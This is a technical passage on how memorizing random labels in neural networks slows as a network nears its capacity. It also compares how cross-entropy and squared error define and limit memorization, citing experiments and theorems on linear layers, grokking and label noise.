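This gives about 37 epochs at f = 0.1, 800 at f = 0.38 and 3,100 at f = 0.5. Each additional tenth of the capacity roughly triples the training time, so the labels interfere with each other.

The curve's predicted times do not depend on whether 0.785 is the right capacity. If the true capacity were twice as large, every f would be half as large and the fitted exponent would double, cancelling the change. This is useful because Song and Ye measured capacity on networks with at most about 21,000 parameters and applied the result to networks with up to two million.

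#### Why the time might grow exponentially

Song and Ye fitted the exponential to their data and did not derive it. They do suggest a mechanism:

1. For each stored point, the correct label's score must stay above V − 1 others. Suppose this restricts V − 1 directions in which the weights can move.
2. An attempted update then loses, on average, a share (V − 1)/P of its squared length for each stored point.
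3. After N points, a share of about exp(−N·(V − 1)/P) is left. If progress is proportional to that share, training time grows as exp(N·(V − 1)/P).

This predicts an exponent between 11.6 and 15.4 for their data sets, while the fitted exponent is 11.11. But they chose the number of restricted directions after seeing the curve and have not measured that number in the transformers.

#### How reliable the curve is

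The curve probably underestimates the time for fuller networks. Song and Ye stopped each run after 5,000 epochs and left out the 1,076 of 4,400 runs that had not reached 99% by then. Near f = 0.5, the averages therefore include only the faster runs. When they allowed 30,000 epochs, two runs at f = 0.486 took 10,416 and 11,724 epochs, while the formula gives about 2,700. Four runs at f = 0.56 and 0.60 did not reach 99% in that time.

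A separate fit that left out the emptier networks has an exponent of 15.5 and gives about 6,800 epochs at f = 0.5. The measured training time also depends on how accuracy is scored. Song and Ye scored each batch during training, with dropout on. Scoring the network after each epoch with dropout off shortened the measured times by a factor of 2 to 14.

The fuller networks were more likely to finish memorizing within 5,000 epochs when trained with larger batches. Of 45 runs at each batch size, 5 finished with batches of 128, 18 with 512, 23 with 2,048 and 31 with the whole data set. This may be because an update on a small batch can improve the fit to its own points at the expense of the others. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that networks fitted more images with small batches than with the whole data set when the labels were true, but not when they were random.

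The best learning rate also fell as the network filled up. At f = 0.036, the highest rate tested, 0.001, was the fastest and took 17 epochs, while 0.0001 took about 120. At f = 0.38, a rate of 0.001 took 814 epochs and 0.0003 took 558. Liu also found that a linear layer needs smaller steps near its capacity.

#### Reconciling the two results

Attri and Guth increased N 16-fold in a network with ample width. If its convolutions preserve the image size, one layer has 8.4 million weights, and storing 50,000 labels requires only about 0.02 bits per weight. Filling the network to that level would lengthen training by about 30% according to Song and Ye's curve, which is less than the time saved by spreading the start-up phase over more points.

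Song and Ye's data sets differ in size by only a factor of two, while f varies 28-fold. A start-up period would therefore barely affect their results, and the effect of filling the network dominates. If both effects are real, adding points to a fixed network should first lower the number of epochs and then raise it. Neither experiment covers a wide enough range to test this.

### Memorizing before learning the rule

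Song and Ye measured memorization time in order to predict grokking, the delay between memorizing a training set and learning the rule. Their task was division modulo a prime p, with half of all possible problems in the training set. For each network size, they compared two times:

- the epochs needed to reach 99% on unseen division problems;
- the epochs needed to memorize random labels carrying the same number of bits.

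Small networks learned the rule faster than they could have memorized the answers, so generalization was not delayed, even in some networks with enough capacity to memorize everything. As networks grew, memorization sped up more than learning the rule did. Grokking began near the size at which memorizing the answers and learning the rule took equal time. Across ten primes, the predicted and observed sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988, although grokking typically began in networks about a third smaller than predicted.

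Song and Ye also extrapolated their formulas to larger primes, where there are more problems to memorize. The formulas predicted that no network size would grok consistently for primes above about 168. This limit was close but slightly too low. Five of the network sizes they tested still grokked consistently at primes from 173 to 191, but none did at 193, 197 or 199.

### How a training budget limits measured capacity

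An experimenter who trains a network for a fixed number of epochs can find only the data sets that it memorizes in that time. Solving Song and Ye's formula for f gives the largest fraction of its capacity that a network can reach. The last column is for a network with 146,112 parameters and 115 possible labels.

| Epochs allowed | Largest f | Bits per parameter | Labels memorized |
|---|---|---|---|
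| 30 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 1,400 |
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 3,200 |
| 300 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 4,800 |
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 6,700 |
| 3,000 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 8,300 |

Training for ten times as many epochs raises f by about 0.21. The measured capacity therefore keeps growing with training time, but more and more slowly, and an experimenter could easily mistake the slowdown for a limit. These figures are for fitting 99% of the labels, so they are lower than capacities that include partial knowledge, such as the 2.4 bits per parameter that Liu measured in MLPs.

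A budget set in epochs lowers the measured capacity of every network by the same factor, because the curve depends only on the number of bits per parameter. Measured capacity still grows in proportion to P. But a fixed number of updates gives larger data sets fewer epochs. Suppose a network reaches f = 0.40 in 1,000 epochs. By the same formula, a network ten times as large, trained with the same batch size and number of updates, would reach only about f = 0.24. Its measured capacity would be only six times as large, so a fixed number of updates can make capacity seem to grow more slowly than P even when it is proportional to P.

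#### Estimating capacity without a budget

Physicists have studied the same problem in linear classifiers trained with the perceptron algorithm, which adjusts the weights whenever it finds a misclassified point. According to *Training a perceptron by a bit sequence*, the average learning time for random points grows as the inverse square of the distance to capacity. The capacity is 2D points, so memorizing 1.98D points takes about 100 times as long as memorizing 1.8D.

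An experimenter can estimate capacity from runs that finish by measuring how learning time grows with the number of points. *Storage of correlated patterns in a perceptron* plots one over the square root of the median learning time against the number of points per input dimension. The plot is close to a straight line, and the capacity is the point where the line reaches zero. Using the median lets the experimenter stop once half of the runs have finished. Leaving out the slowest runs, as Song and Ye did, biases an average, but a median over all runs doesn't depend on how long the slowest ones take.

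It is unclear whether learning time in networks with hidden layers also becomes infinite at some capacity fraction f. Song and Ye's exponential formula gives a finite time for any f. But in their longer runs, raising f from 0.38 to 0.49 lengthened training about 14-fold, while the formula predicts a factor of 3.3. Training time would grow faster than the formula predicts if it became infinite at some f, but a handful of runs is too few to establish that it does.

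For large networks, *Bounds on learning in polynomial time* distinguishes the maximum capacity from the capacity that training can reach in a time that grows only as a power of the network's size. If exceeding the second capacity takes a time that grows exponentially with the network's size, no realistic amount of training can reach the maximum.

Training can also end too early if it stops when the loss no longer improves. For their estimate of 0.785 bits per parameter, Song and Ye stopped training when the loss had not improved by more than 0.0001 for 100 epochs. A network near its capacity can improve more slowly than that and still be memorizing, so the true capacity may be higher.

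## Cross-entropy and squared error compared

The loss affects how long a network trains and which outputs it is trained to produce. A linear layer with one output computes a weighted sum f of D input numbers. If the two labels are +1 and −1, the squared error on a point is zero only when f equals the label, so each point gives an equation that the weights must satisfy. Cross-entropy keeps falling as f moves further to the label's side of zero, so each point gives only an inequality, which requires f to have the same sign as the label.

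With random inputs, D weights can solve N equations if N is at most D, but almost never if N is larger. They can satisfy N inequalities up to about N = 2D, which is Cover's limit. Farné and colleagues find the same two thresholds for a linear model with a vanishing penalty on the weights. The model fits every random label up to one point per dimension with squared error, and up to two with hinge loss, which is zero once the output multiplied by the label reaches 1.

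Inequalities use up fewer weights than equations because some of them hold without any adjustment. In the weight-counting argument for Cover's limit, half of the points at N = 2D are already on the correct side before the classifier adjusts to them, so only the other D points use up weights, as equations would.

The gap widens if some of the labels follow a linear rule. According to the formula of Farné and colleagues, hinge loss can fit about 2.2 points per dimension if half of the labels are random and about 3.8 if a tenth are. For squared error, the threshold stays at 1 point per dimension however small the random share is. Squared error requires each output to equal its label, and a linear rule gives outputs with the right signs but many different sizes, so it does not fit even the labels that follow it.

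### Least squares beyond its limit

When N is larger than D, minimizing squared error (least squares) gives the outputs that come closest to the labels. How many of them have the right sign follows from a short calculation:

1. The outputs are linear in the labels. The output on point i is the sum of H(i, j)·y(j) over all points j, where y(j) is the label of point j and the matrix H depends only on the inputs. H projects the list of N labels onto the D-dimensional space of outputs that the layer can produce.
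2. Multiply the output by the point's own label. The label's contribution to its own output is then H(i, i). The diagonal entries of a projection add up to its dimension, so this contribution averages D/N.
3. The other labels contribute random signs multiplied by H(i, j). Their sum has mean zero, and its variance is the sum of the squares of those entries. In a projection, the squares in a row add up to the diagonal entry, which leaves a variance of about (D/N)(1 − D/N).
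4. A sum of many small random terms is close to a bell curve. The share of points with the right sign is therefore Φ(mean/standard deviation), which simplifies to

share correct = Φ(1/√(N/D − 1)),

where Φ(x) is again the area under the standard bell curve to the left of x. The equations of Farné and colleagues reduce to the same expression when every label is random and the penalty vanishes.

The layer's output on a training point is a weighted average of the point's label, with weight D/N, and the output the layer would give if it had never trained on that point. The two weights are equal when N = 2D.

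| Points per input dimension | Two labels: right sign | Two labels: output at least 0.9 of the way to the label | 40 labels: right label has the highest output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 98% | 40% | over 99.9% |
| 1.5 | 92% | 31% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 84% | 21% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 72% | 7% | 91% |
| 10 | 63% | 0.4% | 49% |

The figures are for large D. In the third column, an output counts if its product with its label is at least 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit. With squared error at N = 2D, this product has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. About 16% of the outputs have the wrong sign, and another 16% overshoot their target, which squared error penalizes as much as an equal shortfall. Slightly below N = 2D, a layer trained long enough with cross-entropy would get every label right.

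The two losses give similar results again when the number of points is far above 2D. When the outputs f are small, the cross-entropy of a point is close to a constant plus (f − 2y)²/8, which is squared error with targets of ±2 instead of ±1. Changing the size of the targets does not change the signs of the outputs. With ten points per dimension, training with either loss fits about 63% of random binary labels. The choice of loss matters most when the number of points is between roughly D and a few times D.

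The last column applies the same reasoning to 40 labels, with one output per label and targets of 1 for the correct label and 0 for the rest. At N = 2D, the correct output averages 0.5, while the other 39 scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.08. Nearly every prediction is right, although the layer satisfies none of its equations and hardly any correct output reaches 0.9. Liu's largest linear experiment had 400 points and 40 input dimensions, or ten points per dimension. By this estimate, least squares would get about 190 of the points right, compared with about 160 for Liu's layer trained with cross-entropy and a fixed learning rate.

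### Why a definition needs its loss

The number of points a squared-error layer has memorized thus depends on the counting rule. In the example with 40 labels and N = 2D, almost all the points count as memorized under the argmax rule, and almost none under a cut-off of 0.9 on the target scale. Memorizing 80 points "at 0.9" means something different for each loss, because 0.9 is a probability for cross-entropy and a position between two target numbers for squared error.

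Treating the outputs as probabilities does not fix this. With two labels, using (1 + f)/2 as the probability of the label +1 would give the correct label a probability above 100% on 16% of the points at N = 2D. The softmax function always gives valid probabilities, but they depend on the scale of the outputs. If a network with 40 labels fits its targets perfectly, with 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others, softmax assigns the correct label e/(e + 39), or 6.5%, which counts as 1.4 bits out of a possible 5.3. Multiplying all the outputs by ten raises the probability to 99.8% without changing what the network has stored. Comparing memorized bits across losses therefore requires fitting this scale first and counting it as one more number taken from the data.

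Some experimenters apply softmax first and then measure the squared error of the resulting probabilities, which is a different loss from squared error on the logits. No finite weights can make this loss exactly zero, because a probability of 1 requires infinitely large logits. But if a network gives the correct label the largest logit on every training example, scaling up its outputs brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero. Fitting the labels therefore requires satisfying inequalities, as with cross-entropy, and the limit of one point per dimension does not apply. Results reported "with squared error" may refer to either version.

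The two thresholds also take different amounts of training to reach. Cross-entropy training takes about ten times as long for each extra nine of confidence, such as going from 99% to 99.9%. With squared error and fixed features, the gap between each component of the outputs and its target shrinks exponentially. If the gap shrinks to a tenth in 100 steps, it shrinks to a hundredth in 200 and a thousandth in 300. A strict cut-off therefore adds only a modest amount of training as long as N is below D. When N is above D, training cannot bring all the outputs to their targets, however long it runs.

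### Counting equations in larger networks

With V labels and one output for each, squared error imposes V equations per point, or N·V in total. If a network can solve about as many equations as it has parameters, it can fit about P/V points exactly. For P = 10,000 and V = 10 that is 1,000 points. (The targets for a point always add up to 1, which arguably makes one equation in ten redundant and raises the estimate to about 1,100.)

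For cross-entropy, the comparable estimate of how many points a network can memorize is its capacity in bits divided by 3.32, the number of bits needed to specify one of ten equally likely labels.

| Basis of the estimate | Points for P = 10,000 and V = 10 |
|---|---|
| Squared error, one equation per parameter | about 1,000 |
| Cross-entropy, 0.785 bits per parameter (Song and Ye) | about 2,400 |
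| Cross-entropy, 2.4 bits per parameter (Liu) | about 7,200 |
| Cross-entropy, 3.6 bits per parameter (Morris and colleagues) | about 10,800 |

These are counting estimates, not theorems. The three rates come from different networks, and Song and Ye describe their maxima as the most their networks stored on a limited set of data sizes, so the networks may be able to store more. The gap between the losses also depends on V. With two labels and a single output, the estimates are 10,000 points for squared error and 24,000 for cross-entropy at Liu's rate. With 40 labels, they are 250 and 4,500.

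In principle, a network with hidden layers can break the equation limit. P parameters cannot fit every possible list of more than P target numbers, but the network only has to fit the one list in the data set, which is made of zeros and ones. The construction by Vardi and colleagues does this with roughly √N parameters for N examples, though ordinary training is unlikely to find it. The limit is therefore a reasonable guess for how much a trained network can fit, but it underestimates what the best choice of weights can fit.

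There is firmer evidence that training can come within a constant factor of the count. Ge, Wang and Zhao (2019), in *Mildly Overparametrized Neural Nets can Memorize Training Data Efficiently*, studied a network with one hidden layer whose units square their inputs. Its output is a quadratic function of the input with D(D + 1)/2 free coefficients, and each training point gives one linear equation for them. They proved that with 2D + 2 hidden units, every set of weights where training could settle has almost no squared error, and that gradient descent with small random perturbations finds such weights. For D = 100, this covers any real-valued targets on 5,050 points, using 20,200 trained weights, or four per point.

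A quadratic boundary with 5,050 coefficients can separate about 10,100 randomly labelled points, because Cover's limit is twice the number of coefficients. A network of this kind could therefore get about twice as many labels right as it can fit exactly, since getting a label right only requires satisfying an inequality, while fitting it exactly requires satisfying an equation.

The factor is much larger when every point has its own label. In the D × D layer that Giorlandino and colleagues studied, each point would impose D equations if the output had to equal the point's label vector, so a layer with D = 100 could fit 100 points. If the right label only has to score highest, the limit is about 755 points. Those points impose about 570,000 inequalities on 10,000 weights, but nearly all of the inequalities hold with a margin.

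The distinction between equations and inequalities may also explain why label smoothing reduced capacity in the experiments of Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues. Label smoothing lowers the target for the correct label from 100% to, say, 91% and gives 1% to each of nine others. Cross-entropy then reaches its minimum only when the correct logit exceeds every other logit by exactly ln 91 (about 4.5), so each example imposes equations on the logits instead of inequalities.

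### When both losses find the same weights

Cross-entropy and squared error are most plausibly interchangeable when D is much larger than N, because both then fit every label, though they may not lead to the same weights. Gradient descent on squared error, started from zero, reaches the smallest weights that make every output equal its label. On cross-entropy, the weights grow without limit, but their direction approaches that of the support vector machine (SVM), the classifier that maximizes the smallest margin. The SVM has the smallest weights for which every output, multiplied by its label, is at least 1.

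The two solutions are identical if all of the SVM's inequalities are equalities. Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2020) proved in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* that this happens for Gaussian inputs, with probability at least 1 − 2/N, if D is larger than 10N·ln N + N − 1. For 100 points, that is more than 4,704 dimensions. The theorem covers any labels chosen independently of the inputs, including random ones. When the solutions are identical, cross-entropy, hinge loss and squared error give the same classifier, except that its scale keeps growing under cross-entropy.

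Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu (2021), in *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features*, located the exact transition between differing and matching solutions at D = 2N·ln N, or about 920 dimensions for 100 points. A test in the paper explains this threshold. It leaves out one point, solves the equations for all the others, and computes the output on the missing point. If that output multiplied by the point's label is above 1, the SVM can leave it there, but squared error has to bring it down to 1. The solutions therefore agree only if no point has a product above 1.

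When D is much larger than N, these left-out outputs are random with variance about N/D. The largest of N of them is about √(2N·ln N/D), which is below 1 if D exceeds 2N·ln N.

The condition fails whenever D is only proportional to N and both are large. With D = 5N, the left-out outputs have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so around 2% of the points would overshoot and the two sets of weights differ slightly, though both still get every label right. Ardeshir and colleagues found the same transition in simulations with many kinds of non-Gaussian inputs. If a few directions carry most of the variation, a smaller effective dimension matters instead of D. Later work, including *New Equivalences Between Interpolation and SVMs* (2023), extends the result to kernel methods and structured features.

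Real image sets are usually far from this regime. Each CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 input values, so even if these varied independently, the solutions would coincide only for training sets of about 270 photographs or fewer. We can infer little from the equivalence about a linear layer near its capacity, where N exceeds D.

Muthukumar and colleagues also show that choosing a loss for testing is separate from choosing one for training. In some regimes, the same weights classify new points almost perfectly but predict their numerical targets no better than a constant would. The paper cites experiments by Hui and Belkin in which modern networks trained with squared error did slightly better than networks trained with cross-entropy on most of the classification tasks.

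### Experiments with both losses

Patel and Sastry (2021), in *Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether the loss affects memorization. They changed 20%, 40% or 60% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and MNIST, always to a wrong class, and trained an Inception-like network and residual networks (convolutional networks with connections that bypass layers). Training error fell close to zero with both cross-entropy and squared error, though this took a few more epochs when more labels were wrong. The one exception was a residual network trained on MNIST with squared error, which still reached high accuracy.

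The result is weaker evidence about equations than it seems, because Patel and Sastry applied squared error to softmax probabilities, so it set inequalities, as cross-entropy does. They also did not test entirely random labels.

They did find a loss that resists. Their "robust log loss" is symmetric, meaning that if we add up the loss an output would incur under each possible label, the total is always the same constant C. With K classes, suppose a label is wrong with probability η and each wrong class is equally likely. If L is the loss under the true label, the average loss is

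(1 − η)·L + η·(C − L)/(K − 1) = (1 − η·K/(K − 1))·L + a constant.

If a loss has the same total over all K labels for every output, uniform label noise at a rate η below (K − 1)/K, or 90% for ten classes, shrinks the differences in expected loss between outputs without changing which output is best. With ten classes and η = 0.4, the differences are multiplied by 0.56. Cross-entropy lacks this property because its total varies with the output and has no upper limit. The total for squared error on softmax probabilities also varies, but only between 9 and 18 with ten classes.

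With 20% or 40% wrong labels, training accuracy under the symmetric loss was lower than on clean data by almost exactly the share of wrong labels. The networks had ignored the wrong labels and reproduced the original ones about as well as networks trained on clean data. The formula alone does not explain this, because it describes an average over many draws of the noise, and a network trained on one fixed draw could still lower its loss by memorizing each wrong label. Part of the resistance to memorization probably comes from training, since the symmetric loss is bounded and has a smaller gradient than cross-entropy on a point whose given label has a very low probability.

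In *Memorization-Dilation*, Nguyen, Levie and colleagues (2023) trained identical networks with cross-entropy, label smoothing and squared error on pairs of classes from four image collections, with 2.5% to 40% label noise and ten runs per setting. They measured memorization as the distance between the network's internal representation of a training image with a corrupted label and the average representation of unseen images from its true class. This distance was smaller with label smoothing than with cross-entropy, but the relationship between memorization and the spread of unseen images' representations followed the same curve for both losses. Squared error followed a different curve, which suggests that it favours different solutions. The networks had nine hidden layers of 2,048 units, with more than 33 million weights, and the measure does not count reproduced labels, so the study leaves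 open which loss leads a network to store more labels.

*When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) reports the most recent runs with cross-entropy and with squared error. Four fifths of the images in its training sets were CIFAR-10 cats and dogs with true labels, and the other fifth were cars with random labels.

| | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
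| Training images | 7,000 | 6,144 |
| Randomly labelled cars | 1,400 | 1,228 |
| Parameters per network | about 7,000, 70,000 or 700,000 | about 2.7 million |
| Image changes during training | none | random crops and mirror images |
| Learning rate | constant | rises, then falls |
| Epochs | 1,500 | 1,000 to 2,000 |

The larger, deeper networks trained with squared error classified every car according to its random label, which satisfied all the inequalities, but they had not solved the equations because their squared error was still above zero and falling when the runs ended. With cross-entropy, all five network designs matched every car's random label, and the loss kept falling as their confidence grew.

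Because the recipes differ in nearly every row of the table, the results do not show which loss memorizes faster or more. Another series of runs allows a closer comparison because it used the same residual network and data sets with both losses. It varied the number of images from 1,536 to 9,216 and the share of random labels up to 80%. Under both recipes, the network memorized all the random labels in every run that had them, but the learning-rate schedule and the changes made to the images still differed. These networks were also far too large to reveal a difference in capacity, since even 5,000 random binary labels amount to only about 0.002 bits per parameter.

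Boncoraglio and Zdeborová asked whether fitting random labels harms predictions on new images, and they saw almost no harm in the larger networks. Their theory of the effect covers only squared error and describes how the kernel models of the Rules-and-Facts setting change during training without a penalty on the weights. The critical ratio between a kernel's nonlinear and linear parts is the same one that Farné and colleagues found for fully trained models. Test error eventually rises if the ratio is below this value, so stopping early helps, while at higher ratios it falls until the model fits every label exactly but ends higher than it would at the critical ratio. At exactly the critical ratio, fitting every label gives a lower test error than any other kernel in the family reaches at any stopping time.

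The critical ratio does not depend on the number of points per dimension and is never below 0.57. A ReLU kernel's ratio is 0.36, so early stopping always helps it at least a little. The benefit can be small. For one kernel mapped in detail, it was a few tenths of a percentage point.

No controlled comparison of the two losses on random labels in small networks with hidden layers seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Such a comparison would use the same network and data for both losses, tune the learning rate separately for each, and compute squared error on the raw outputs. With 10,000 parameters and ten labels, the counting estimate predicts that squared error cannot reach zero on more than about 1,000 points. If the network behaves like the linear layer, the number of labels it gets right should keep rising as the dataset grows well past 1,000 points.
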